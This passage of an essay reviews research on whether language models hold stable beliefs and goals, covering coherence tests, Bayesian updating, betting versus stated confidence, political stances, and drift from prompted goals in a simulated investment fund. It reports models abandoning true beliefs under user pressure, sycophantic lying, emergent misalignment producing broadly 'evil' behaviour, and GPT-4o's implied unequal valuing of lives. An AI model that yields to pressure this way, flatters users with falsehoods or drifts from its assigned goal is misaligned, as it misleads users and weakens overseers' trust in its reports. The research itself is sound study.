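Holists need a way to compare meanings between networks, because two models' vectors may differ in length and their individual numbers have no common interpretation. Grindrod answers that two models capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. If "beech" is closest to "elm", "oak" and "birch" in each, it doesn't matter where the group lies in either space.

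Some evidence, including Xu and colleagues' comparison of 67 models, suggests that capable models match in roughly this sense. Ying and colleagues found a more specific match between Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. In both families, post-training moved the representation of sycophantic lying further from those of other kinds of falsehood. For Llama 70B, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 at detecting sycophantic lies before post-training and 0.62 after.

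If two models relate beech to other woods in the same way, an observer who knows how one of them reasons about garden benches has some basis for predicting how the other will. Such a match would help to explain why one generalisation can cover several models. Lalumera's middle grade of publicity requires this similarity in cognitive content, and researchers can measure it before making the prediction.

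A similar arrangement would not prove that the models share concepts. They learn from overlapping collections of text, so the similarity may only reflect the same habits of writing. Two models could also have the same arrangement when only one of them uses it to answer. And, as Putnam's thought experiment about a distant planet shows, the arrangement doesn't determine what the concepts are about. Chalmers accepts that a log of a model's attitudes may therefore need facts about the model's surroundings as well as its activations.

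A mismatch between two models' vectors wouldn't prove that the models lack a shared concept. W. V. Quine compared people who speak the same language to bushes that a gardener has clipped into identical elephants, with the twigs and branches arranged differently inside each. Levinstein and Herrmann apply this comparison to language models. If two people can share the concept WATER even though their brains differ in detail, two models could share it even if their vectors differ.

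## Tests of whether beliefs hold steady across prompts and samples

If a doctor thinks a patient probably has kidney disease, she will order a test, tell a colleague that the disease is likely, and refuse to bet that the patient is healthy. Anyone who sees her do two of these things can predict the third. Researchers look for similar consistency in language models by asking about one case in several ways, or several times, and checking whether the answers fit together as they would if they came from a single opinion.

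In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder tested whether models' beliefs hold steady across prompts and samples, and concluded that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs. In the same month, Andrews and Sarkar reported in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that the probabilities that models give often contradict one another. Both conclusions are well supported, and they are compatible because the two teams set very different standards for consistency.

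### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder gave nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from an American health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. In the third, the model read about a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

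They asked 16 questions about each case. Three asked the model for a likelihood: one as a probability, one as a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges. Another asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, without giving a rule for making it. The other twelve asked for a decision and gave a rule, in one of three framings.

| Framing | Instruction for a threshold of one third |
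|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% |
| Costs | Missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | Accepting wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not |

These instructions all require the same decision. If $p$ is the probability of disease, the bet's expected gain is $2p - (1-p)$, which is positive when $p$ is above one third. Smolin and Wilder also used thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

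They then assumed that one hidden number, $z$, lay behind all 16 answers about a case, and interpreted it as the model's degree of belief that, say, the patient has kidney disease. If $t$ is the threshold and $P$ is the probability that the model says yes, then

$$\operatorname{logit} P = a + b\,(\operatorname{logit} z - \operatorname{logit} t), \qquad \text{where } \operatorname{logit} x = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

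Here $a$ is a general leaning towards yes or no, and $b$ is how strongly the decision depends on the gap between the belief and the threshold. For example, a made-up model with $a = 0$, $b = 2$ and $t = 1/3$ answers yes 80% of the time when $z$ is 0.5 and 20% of the time when $z$ is 0.2. A larger $b$ would bring it closer to always answering yes above the threshold and never below it, while if $b$ were zero, its belief would have no effect on its answer.

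Smolin and Wilder used this formula to predict answers to kinds of question that they had left out when estimating $a$ and $b$. In their main analysis, each yes-or-no question had its own $a$ and $b$, with no stated threshold. In both analyses, they estimated $a$ and $b$ from one set of cases. For each new case, they then inferred $z$ from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

### How well one number predicts the answers

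Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and the scores roughly followed the models' general ability.

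The predictions for the strongest models also held up when Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula on two framings or two domains and tested it on the third. The domain test is harder, because an observer who has watched a model screen patients has to predict how it will vote in Werewolf. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one didn't improve the predictions.

For the best models, the answer to "estimate the probability" had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. At least for questions of this kind, users may therefore be able to learn what a strong model believes by just asking it, as they ordinarily do, rather than by posing 16 questions.

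Framing still affected the weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief before accepting a bet than before making the same decision under another description. Smolin and Wilder found these effects largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined for them. The effects suggest that a weaker model can have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities. The same seems a reasonable thing to say of a person who is surer of rain today than yesterday but has no idea what odds to accept.

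A model can score high for ranking cases even if its estimate for each one varies quite a lot. For example, a healthy 25-year-old is easy to tell from a 70-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure, so a model could rank the two correctly every time while its estimate for either moved by several points. Smolin and Wilder also dropped cases in which any of the 16 answers was in the wrong format. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but almost none for the GPT-5.6 models.

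The medical result alone would not convince a sceptic, because a spreadsheet that calculated a patient's risk and compared it with a threshold would also pass the test. On an interpretationist view, it matters that the same simple account of belief and decision works across material as different as the medical task and Werewolf, which the spreadsheet couldn't play.

The test also left out many of the situations in which people find models unreliable. Every question concerned a single unknown with two possible answers, and nobody argued with the model or gave it a role beyond the task. The description of the patient or the game stayed the same, so the study shows how answers vary with the form of the question but not how they vary when the facts are reworded.

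### Reasoning about the same case again

Smolin and Wilder also tested how much a model's opinion depends on the random choices in its written reasoning, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They sampled five separate pieces of reasoning from each model for each of 30 cases per domain. They then had the model continue from each piece five times and give a probability, which produced 750 answers per model and domain.

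About half the variation in the probabilities the model gave for the same case came from which piece of reasoning it had started from. For example, one piece of reasoning about a suspected werewolf might lead to answers of around 70%, and another to answers of around 40%. The random choices made while reasoning therefore seem to have changed the model's opinion, not just the words it used.

In a second experiment, they again inferred $z$ from some answers and predicted others. The predictions were usually better when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning, but answers that followed different reasoning about the same case still had considerable predictive value. So two conversations with one model seem to begin with similar opinions, which diverge as each conversation produces its own reasoning. This gives some support to attributing beliefs both to individual conversations and to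 something they all share. Neither of the two models was among the strongest in the study, and a better reasoner might reach the same conclusion more reliably.

Repeating a question within one conversation can also change a model's answer. *From Drift to Coherence* describes an experiment in which a model repeatedly answered the same multiple-choice question. The probabilities of its answers drifted early in the series. On average they should have stayed the same, because a model's own earlier answer is not new evidence about the world.

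The prompt changes once it includes the earlier answers, so this is no longer pure sampling variation. People can similarly talk themselves into a view by repeating it.

### Whether the probabilities add up

Andrews and Sarkar asked about share prices. They gave a model 60 days of returns for an unnamed company and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges, measured in standard deviations. There were 14 such questions, and each went into a separate conversation. In one of the worse results, the model gave these probabilities:

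| Next day's return | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 40.00% |
| Between 0 and 1 | 38.33% |
| Between −1 and 1 | 81.67% |

The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 78.33%. Someone betting at these odds could bet on the first two and against the third, and make money whatever the price did. With equal stakes, the guaranteed profit is a third of the gap, or about 1.1 cents for every dollar at stake. A set of bets that wins in every outcome is called a Dutch book, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar used the largest guaranteed profit as their measure.

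The same number measures how far the answers are from being coherent. A profit of 0.01 means that someone could make all the probabilities coherent by moving each one by at most one percentage point. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, averaged 0.002, or a fifth of a point. It was the most coherent of 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.2, or 20 points. This hundredfold difference makes it misleading to describe all 15 models simply as incoherent.

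Sampling explains little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B. When Andrews and Sarkar asked it each question five times, 95% of the answers were identical every time. Irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. The profit rose when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning or a phone battery at 70%, and in the worst cases it was about ten times higher.

One of the most damaging remarks was that the user's gut feeling put the probability at around 70%. A model might treat this as weak evidence, but it accompanied every question. If the remark raises both the model's probability that a return will fall in a given range and its probability that the return won't, the two will add up to more than 100%.

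When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly reports that stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation, but that probabilities from separate conversations often broke basic rules, including the rule that two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.

This result is expected if each conversation is a separate believer. It could also occur because a model that sees all the questions together can do the arithmetic and make its answers match, whether or not it had a settled opinion before it was asked.

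Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, checked a different rule with medical cases. Suppose a model says that a patient has a 40% chance of having high blood pressure, and that the chance of heart disease is 30% with high blood pressure and 10% without it. Its overall estimate for heart disease should then be

$$0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 18\%$$

(The numbers are made up.) Models usually deviated further from this rule than a standard statistical method trained on the same kind of data, and none of the four tested was consistently better than the others.

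### Changing an opinion by the right amount

A believer should also respond to evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the right size of response. If $H$ is a hypothesis and $E$ the evidence, then

$$\Pr(H \mid E) = \frac{\Pr(E \mid H)\,\Pr(H)}{\Pr(E)}$$

For example, a model might assign a 10% chance to a patient having a disease, and estimate that a test comes out positive for 80% of people who have it and 20% of people who don't. After a positive result, it should raise its estimate for the patient to about 31%. Researchers can get all of these numbers from the model itself.

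An earlier version of *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found that some models' new probabilities differed from the correct update by up to 30% on average. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models followed Bayes' theorem more closely. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* found in October 2026 that models from several families and years did not update accurately unless they could reason first.

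Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. Some produced updates very close to Bayes' theorem, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often did better on the task.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities described the world poorly to begin with. If a model treats a useless test as reliable, following Bayes' theorem will make it confident in the wrong answer, and a cruder method may do less harm. A departure from the theorem therefore shows that a model's probabilities are inconsistent with one another, but the model may still be using the evidence. A rule of thumb that the model applies regularly may be just as useful for predicting its behaviour.

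### Stated beliefs and actions

A model could state coherent probabilities that have nothing to do with what it does. Yamin and colleagues looked for this mismatch in GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning, GPT-5 with very little, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, they asked for the probability that a patient had some condition. In another, they gave the same information and asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

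Their main test assumes nothing about what the model wants. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only some of them. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its decisions contain information that the stated probability left out, and in that sense the model "knows more than it says".

All 16 combinations of model and medical condition failed this test, most by modest margins. Adding a model's decision to its stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by about 5 or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. In nine of the combinations, a higher stated probability clearly went with choices that made more sense if the patient was ill. The results for six others were compatible with this pattern, and only Llama's decisions about children with fever clearly went against it.

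Yamin and colleagues also compared rewording a prompt with repeating it. In the reworded version, they told the model that they would score its estimate by squared error. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed their probabilities about as much as they did when the original prompt was repeated, so the new wording had little effect of its own. Llama 4 Scout changed its probabilities considerably more. The test of wording is small, but the comparison with repeated prompts matters because any two answers will probably differ somewhat.

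Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, got much worse results. They asked seven models released in 2024 and 2025 how likely various future events were, then had them bet on those events at a forecasting site's odds. Each model bet in the direction its stated confidence implied at most 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet against their stated confidence in most cases.

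The betting prompt included the market's estimate, which the models had not seen when they stated their own. A sensible forecaster would take that estimate into account, but it shouldn't reverse her bet. If she thinks an event is 70% likely and the market's estimate is 50%, she might lower hers to 60%, but she should still bet that the event will happen.

Part of the result could come from a simpler mistake, which is to bet on the more likely outcome whatever the odds. If a model thinks an event is 70% likely and the market odds imply 85%, it should bet against the event, because by its estimate the market's figure is too high. A model making this mistake would bet for the event, although its belief would still be guiding its bet. Pal and colleagues first checked that the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, and most could, but the check doesn't rule this mistake out because neither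 side of a fair coin is more likely.

In one of their two experiments without odds, a model answering trivia questions could call a search tool if it was unsure. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models tended to search more and defer to the user more when less confident, but the relationship was weak for several of them. GPT-4o was best at deferring selectively, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than much smaller models. A model whose confidence predicted its accuracy well wasn't much more likely to act on that confidence.

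*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise found that models' stated confidence was informative, but that they mostly kept answering even when the penalty for errors made declining the better choice. Training may partly explain this, since developers have usually rewarded models for attempting an answer.

Newer models can do better if they reason first. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a table of past cases and asked separately for a probability and for decisions in which the penalties for error varied. On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in either when they reasoned first. On harder problems they made worse decisions, mainly because they got the probabilities wrong.

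Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often failed to act on its own estimates. Even when Sun and colleagues told it the probability, it chose the action that fit only 87 to 90% of the time. So it sometimes failed to work out what a belief implied, which is different from lacking the belief.

Sun and colleagues then trained models on these problems. When they rewarded only good decisions, the decisions improved but the stated probabilities did not. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned a shortcut from evidence to action. This should worry representationalists, who require a belief to play a role in producing behaviour, because it shows that a model can act well even when the probability it reports plays little part in its decisions. Some other internal state might still produce them.

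### Political opinions

A 2024 study by Jared Moore and colleagues, cited in a paper on core beliefs by Sokol and colleagues, found that models answered reasonably consistently on simple factual topics when questions were reworded, translated or reformatted, but less consistently on controversial ones. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues with five ways of prompting, and found that only some positions changed with the prompt. In disputes between countries that speak different languages, models tended to support the side whose language was used in the prompt.

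That last result is hard to explain if the model is expressing an opinion about the dispute itself, because translating a question into Arabic or Turkish provides no evidence about who is right. A model might reasonably guess something about the user from the language, but if it changes its answer on that basis, it is adapting to its audience. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists other things that earlier researchers found to affect models' political positions, including the model's assigned persona and the user's identity.

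*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares 41 models with people and politicians. On a survey about 46 policies, the models gave consistently liberal or conservative answers. But when they voted on bills from the US Congress and cases from the Supreme Court, they sided sometimes with one party and sometimes with the other. The typical member of Congress votes with their party about 95% of the time, going by the reported variance. The typical model split its votes between the parties about 79 to 21 on bills and close to evenly on court cases.

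This may only show that models recognise a liberal policy when a survey describes it, but not when they read it in the text of a bill. The paper notes that the political direction of a bill or case is rarely obvious. A voter who answered the same survey might also split her votes between parties if she had to read the bills without knowing who had proposed them. Siding with different parties on different bills isn't a contradiction, since people can have good reasons to reject a party line. The result is a reason not to predict a model's votes from its survey answers, but it is weaker evidence that the model has no opinion about any particular bill.

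### Pressure to say that the Earth is flat

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five claims that hardly anyone doubts: the Earth is round, the Apollo Moon landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. They call a belief "core" if many other beliefs depend on it. People normally keep such beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them.

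Their conversations used four kinds of pressure:

- Sceptical arguments, for instance that the model only repeats its training data and has no way to check it.
- Appeals to friendship and trust, such as asking the model to choose between the user and the anonymous texts that trained it.
- Attempts to turn the model's small concessions into large ones.
- Complaints about the way the model was arguing, for example that it always found a graceful way to avoid committing itself.

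None of this was evidence about the shape of the Earth. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as having given way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement, but excluded answers that the model marked as hypothetical.

All eight models that Sokol and colleagues tried in October 2025 gave way, typically within three to eight turns. The eight newer models they tried in February 2026 varied more. According to the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, GPT-5-mini gave way on all five beliefs, while GPT-5.2 gave way on none in 65 turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also held out. GPT-5.2 would reason from the premise that the Earth is flat but would not accept it as fact.

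In the later version, however, every model eventually gave way, including GPT-5.2. The models that had resisted longest gave way after further arguments about how they were arguing. GPT-5.2 had already shown a weakness in the supplement, where Sokol and colleagues gave it a "friendly" personality and pressed it about the Moon landings. It eventually answered that if it had to give a number, it would be 50%.

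Some models returned to their original positions. Gemini 3 Pro declared that evolution was false, but when the user demanded that it repeat this without caveats, it refused, saying it had been trying to go along with the user's framework. GPT-5-mini also returned to its original position on several beliefs.

These recoveries make it less clear that the models had lost the belief. They may have been pretending, like the chatbot that played a flat-earther for Ben. Sokol and colleagues left out answers labelled as hypothetical, but they admit that a model could still have been pretending without saying so. They could have tested for this by dropping the argument and asking for help with something ordinary, as Ben did with the geography homework.

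Their way of counting also makes failure likely. They ran each conversation five times and recorded that a model gave way at some turn if it did so in even one run. If a model gave way in a tenth of runs, and the runs were independent, the chance of catching it at least once in five would be

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

This is a fair test of whether a model can fail, but it can't show how often a model does. The reported results don't include how often the models gave way or how many of the failures were outright endorsements.

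They also didn't put any people through the same conversations. Most people would presumably refuse to say that 2 + 2 = 5 to please a friend. But the sceptical arguments resemble ones that philosophers have struggled with since Descartes, and a student who concedes in a seminar that she can't prove she is awake still acts afterwards as if she is. So if someone says "I can't be certain of anything", we need to see how she then acts before we can infer much about what she believes.

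Even so, a model's first answer doesn't reliably predict what it will say after 20 turns of pressure. Models also have a strong tendency to accommodate the user, and in some models this tendency eventually outweighs whatever belief explained the first answer.

### Why the results differ

The studies changed different things about the prompt and had different ideas of a consistent answer.

| Study | Variation it mainly bears on | What counted as consistent |
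|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder, main test | Wording, including the form of the question | One hidden number predicts most answers |
| Smolin and Wilder, branching test | Sampling | Similar probabilities after separate reasoning |
| Andrews and Sarkar | Wording and irrelevant context | The probabilities fit together exactly |
| Chen and colleagues | Context that adds evidence | Updates follow Bayes' theorem |
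| Yamin and colleagues | Wording, including the change from a report to a decision | The stated probability accounts for the decision |
| Pal and colleagues | The change from a report to an action, and context that adds pressure | Bets, searches and concessions match stated confidence |
| Alali and colleagues | Wording and language | The model takes the same side |
| Sokol and colleagues | Context that adds pressure | The model never gives way in any run |

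Differences between models explain some of the disagreement. Pal and colleagues' models are one or two years older than GPT-5.6 Terra, and several studies found that more capable models were more consistent. Reasoning also helps, as the results for GPT-5.5 show. But GPT-5.6 did well in Smolin and Wilder's test and still fell short of perfect coherence in Andrews and Sarkar's, so the choice of models can't explain all of the disagreement. Neither study included Claude Fable 5.2, which is newer.

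The standard of consistency matters more in that comparison. If a model gave a patient a 31% chance of kidney disease when asked one way and 33% when asked another, Smolin and Wilder could still predict almost all its decisions. Andrews and Sarkar would rightly record an inconsistency, since one event can't have two probabilities. But the gap hardly matters for explaining what the model does. A doctor whose estimates moved by two points would have ordinary beliefs, and nobody would expect her to notice the difference.

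A gap of 20 points, by contrast, would often change the decision. This suggests judging the results of coherence tests by whether the inconsistency is large enough to spoil the predictions that the belief is supposed to support. It usually isn't when the strongest models answer calm questions about facts, but it often is for weaker models and for many political questions.

Hostile pressure is harder to compare with the rest, because none of these studies measured whether the hidden number changed along with the model's words. Researchers could test this by arguing with a model until it said that a healthy patient was certainly ill, then asking Smolin and Wilder's 16 questions in the same conversation. If the model still made decisions that suited a healthy patient, it would only have been agreeing with the user. If its decisions all changed together, that would look much more like a change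 of belief, though an unfounded one, since the user had given it no evidence.

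## Tests of whether goals hold steady across contexts

Smolin and Wilder could infer a model's degree of belief from its decisions partly because, in most of their questions, they told it how to weigh one mistake against another. Outside an experiment, an observer has to infer a model's beliefs and goals together, since many combinations of beliefs and goals can explain a single act.

### Goals and habits

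A man walks to the same bakery every Saturday and buys a loaf. He may go because he wants bread or out of habit, and on an ordinary Saturday nobody could tell which. If the bakery is shut, a man who wants bread will try the supermarket. If a neighbour has already given him a loaf, he'll stay at home, whereas a man acting from habit may go anyway. On holiday in a strange town, a man who wants bread will look for a shop that sells it, but we can't predict from his bakery habit what he would do there.

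A goal leads to different actions in different circumstances, persists despite obstacles, and explains choices in settings the observer hasn't seen before. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use a definition by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that captures much of this. Someone desires a thing if she is inclined to do whatever would make it happen, supposing her beliefs are true. Because of the condition about beliefs, a man who sets off to buy bread still counts as wanting it even if, unknown to him, the bakery closed down last week.

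Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the definition to Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is a program that runs on GPT-3.5 and keeps a file of its observations in plain English. The model rates how important each memory is, draws general conclusions from the memories, and writes a plan for the day. One resident's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. This resident met every other resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked the answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal, little would unify these many conversations.

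When an agent planning a party sends invitations, that is good evidence that it chose means to an end, but a model following a stock script would send them too. To distinguish the two, a researcher could make the venue unavailable on the morning of the party and see whether the agent finds another.

Some philosophers would require more than behaviour to say that a system has desires. On the hedonic theory, an agent desires something only if it is disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have got it, so a system without feelings has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act out of duty without feeling pleasure and would still want to do the right thing.

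### Goals from the prompt and goals from training

The party planner got its goal from a sentence in a file. If the programmers had deleted that sentence before the simulation began, nothing else about the agent would have led it to plan a party. Training might also give a model goals, such as being helpful, that affect every conversation without anyone mentioning them.

A goal given in the prompt can explain what a model does only while the prompt is in its context window. It is still a goal, just as an employee who takes on cost-cutting may want to cut costs only while she has the job. But to predict what the model will do in a new conversation, a user needs to know about its goals from training.

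A sentence at the top of a transcript can still affect what an agent does 90,000 tokens later. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the mechanism. For each token, the model stores pairs of vectors. Each pair has a key, which indicates what kind of information is there, and a value, which holds the information. At every later token, the model computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 of these connections, because the model stores 8 pairs per token in each of its 80 layers and there are 100 earlier tokens.

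The model can therefore draw on the original sentence directly at every step. But it has the same access to everything else in the transcript, including any actions that went against the goal.

### What a chatbot might want

In *What does ChatGPT want? An interpretationist guide* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman try to identify a chatbot's desires. Beckmann and Butlin describe them as looking for something whose behaviour an observer can predict by attributing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Goldstein and Lederman think a whole model doesn't qualify because the same weights can produce a helpful assistant, a flat-earther and a pirate, so no such set predicts the model's behaviour well enough.

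An assistant in an ordinary conversation is a more promising case, and two obvious candidates for its goals are predicting text and being helpful.

The first candidate for a model's goal is predicting the next token, which is what developers train models to do. But *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues, as Millière and Buckner do, that models do more than predict.

A desire to predict text also explains chatbots' behaviour poorly. On Stalnaker's definition, a chatbot that wanted its predictions to come true would tend to steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict, such as the alphabet repeated endlessly. Chatbots don't do this. Attributing the desire to a chatbot is also almost useless to an observer, because she would have to know what text was likely to come next before she could work out what the chatbot would write.

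Attributing a desire to be helpful to the assistant works much better. We can then predict that it will correct a program, translate a letter and look up a train time, tasks that have little in common except that a user wanted them done. We can also predict that its means will vary with the circumstances. For example, it will search the web when it lacks the information and answer directly when it has it.

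A desire to help does not predict an assistant's refusals. An observer can add a desire to avoid harm, but the two desires often conflict, so they are compatible with almost any answer unless she knows how strong each one is. She could estimate their strengths from some conversations and then try to predict the assistant's answers in others. If she had to re-estimate them for every conversation, she would only be recording what the assistant did.

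Experiments on "emergent misalignment", which Beckmann and Butlin discuss, suggest that training can change something more general than a set of habits. Researchers train a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, and the model then behaves like a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations. A habit of writing bad code wouldn't affect those conversations. Beckmann and Butlin attribute the spread to directions in the model's activations that correspond to different characters. The training may have changed a goal, or a manner of speaking and behaving that villains in the training text share.

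### Fitting choices to a scale

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for preferences that 23 models had acquired in training. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and sampled the model's answers repeatedly.

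They then tried to place all the outcomes on one scale. Each outcome $x$ gets an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the gap between the two outcomes into a probability. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1 and a new mug has 0. If both variances are 1, the model should choose the parrot 76% of the time. If both are 0.25, it should do so 92% of the time. (These numbers are made up.) A computer finds the averages and variances that best match the model's choices, and the researchers check them against other choices.

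A scale that gives each option a number can't represent preferences that go in a circle, such as preferring a parrot to a mug, the mug to a bicycle and the bicycle to the parrot. Someone who tossed a coin for each of these three choices would produce a circle a quarter of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. The scale also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices.

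Since the samples were independent, a model couldn't have used its earlier choices to keep later ones consistent. Something that persists across conversations must have produced the order, but it needn't be a goal. A model could rank outcomes by how favourably people write about them, and that ranking would be just as free of cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence that models do more than rank outcomes. They made up 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings, one good and one bad. If the first situation leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the second only 20%, someone who cares about the ending should value the first situation more. Larger models made choices that fitted this pattern better. The fit was poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so the models seem to have valued some situations as means to a good ending.

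They also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest just over 60% of the time, which makes their rankings a rather weak basis for prediction. The questions also tested only what the models said they would do, which may differ from how they would act.

Larger models' rankings were also more similar to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. Someone who knew one large model's preferences could therefore guess at another's, as with two people who share a culture.

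### A neutral option

The most disturbing result in "Utility Engineering" is an estimate, based on GPT-4o's choices, that the model would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it might deny any such preference if asked outright.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected in *Randomness, Not Representation* that this result came from forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries in every possible pair, using two scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

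The two results are compatible. A shopper who doesn't care which of two identical tins she buys may usually take the one on the right, but that doesn't mean she would pay more for it. Similarly, GPT-4o might have a slight leaning that shows only when it has to choose. That leaning would be stable, but it would explain very little of what the model does when other answers are available.

However, nearly everyone would say "no preference" about the value of lives in different countries, and training may have taught the model to say the same. If so, its neutral answers would not show its preferences. Researchers could settle this by giving an agent a practical task, such as dividing an aid budget between two similar disasters, without asking it to compare lives. Khan and colleagues also tried the neutral option with only one model and only on countries, so most of the ranking of 500 outcomes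 has not been tested this way.

The preferences a model expresses can depend on the form of the question. Researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and changed only the order of the answers or whether the model had to reply with a number or with words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. An observer who called a model's values "Japanese" or "Nigerian" based on one version of the survey might choose another country after reversing the order of the options.

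In another experiment, models compared job applicants' cover letters that expressed different values, such as individual achievement or teamwork. Asking a model to give its reasons before its rating changed the ratings a lot for letters about long-term and short-term thinking, but hardly at all for letters about respect for hierarchy. This is weaker evidence of instability than the results from reversing the options, because thinking first can reasonably change someone's mind. Since the effect varied between values, each preference should probably be checked separately.

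Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always answers "A" therefore chooses each outcome half the time, and the method records it as indifferent. This is a sensible way to measure the preferences that remain once the effect of position cancels out. But a user asks her question in only one order, so the answer she gets reflects both the model's preference and the effect of position.

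### Drift from a goal in the prompt

Ranking outcomes is easier than pursuing one of them for a long time. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund called Apex Capital. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context window, set a goal such as minimising the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. Each quarter, the model received new prices and could buy and sell shares. Some companies suited the goal and others suited a competing one, such as maximising profit.

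The researchers then put pressure on the agent through news stories about how well rival funds were doing and emails from investors complaining about the strategy, but no message told it to change its goal. They measured drift by subtracting the share of its budget that the agent put into suitable companies under pressure from the share it put there without pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2.

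Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the prompt merely stated the goal of maximising profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to minimise emissions. The drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's one and only goal.

However, an agent can pass this test by habit, for example by buying shares in a wind farm in the first quarter and doing much the same in every later one. Arike and colleagues therefore made a harder version, in which the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary step. It then had to notice when the fund reached a certain size, sell its polluting companies and return to cutting emissions.

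GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it sold slightly fewer of its old shares than it should have. After the switch, Claude did the opposite of everything it had been doing in order to pursue the goal in the prompt, which was the only thing connecting the two phases.

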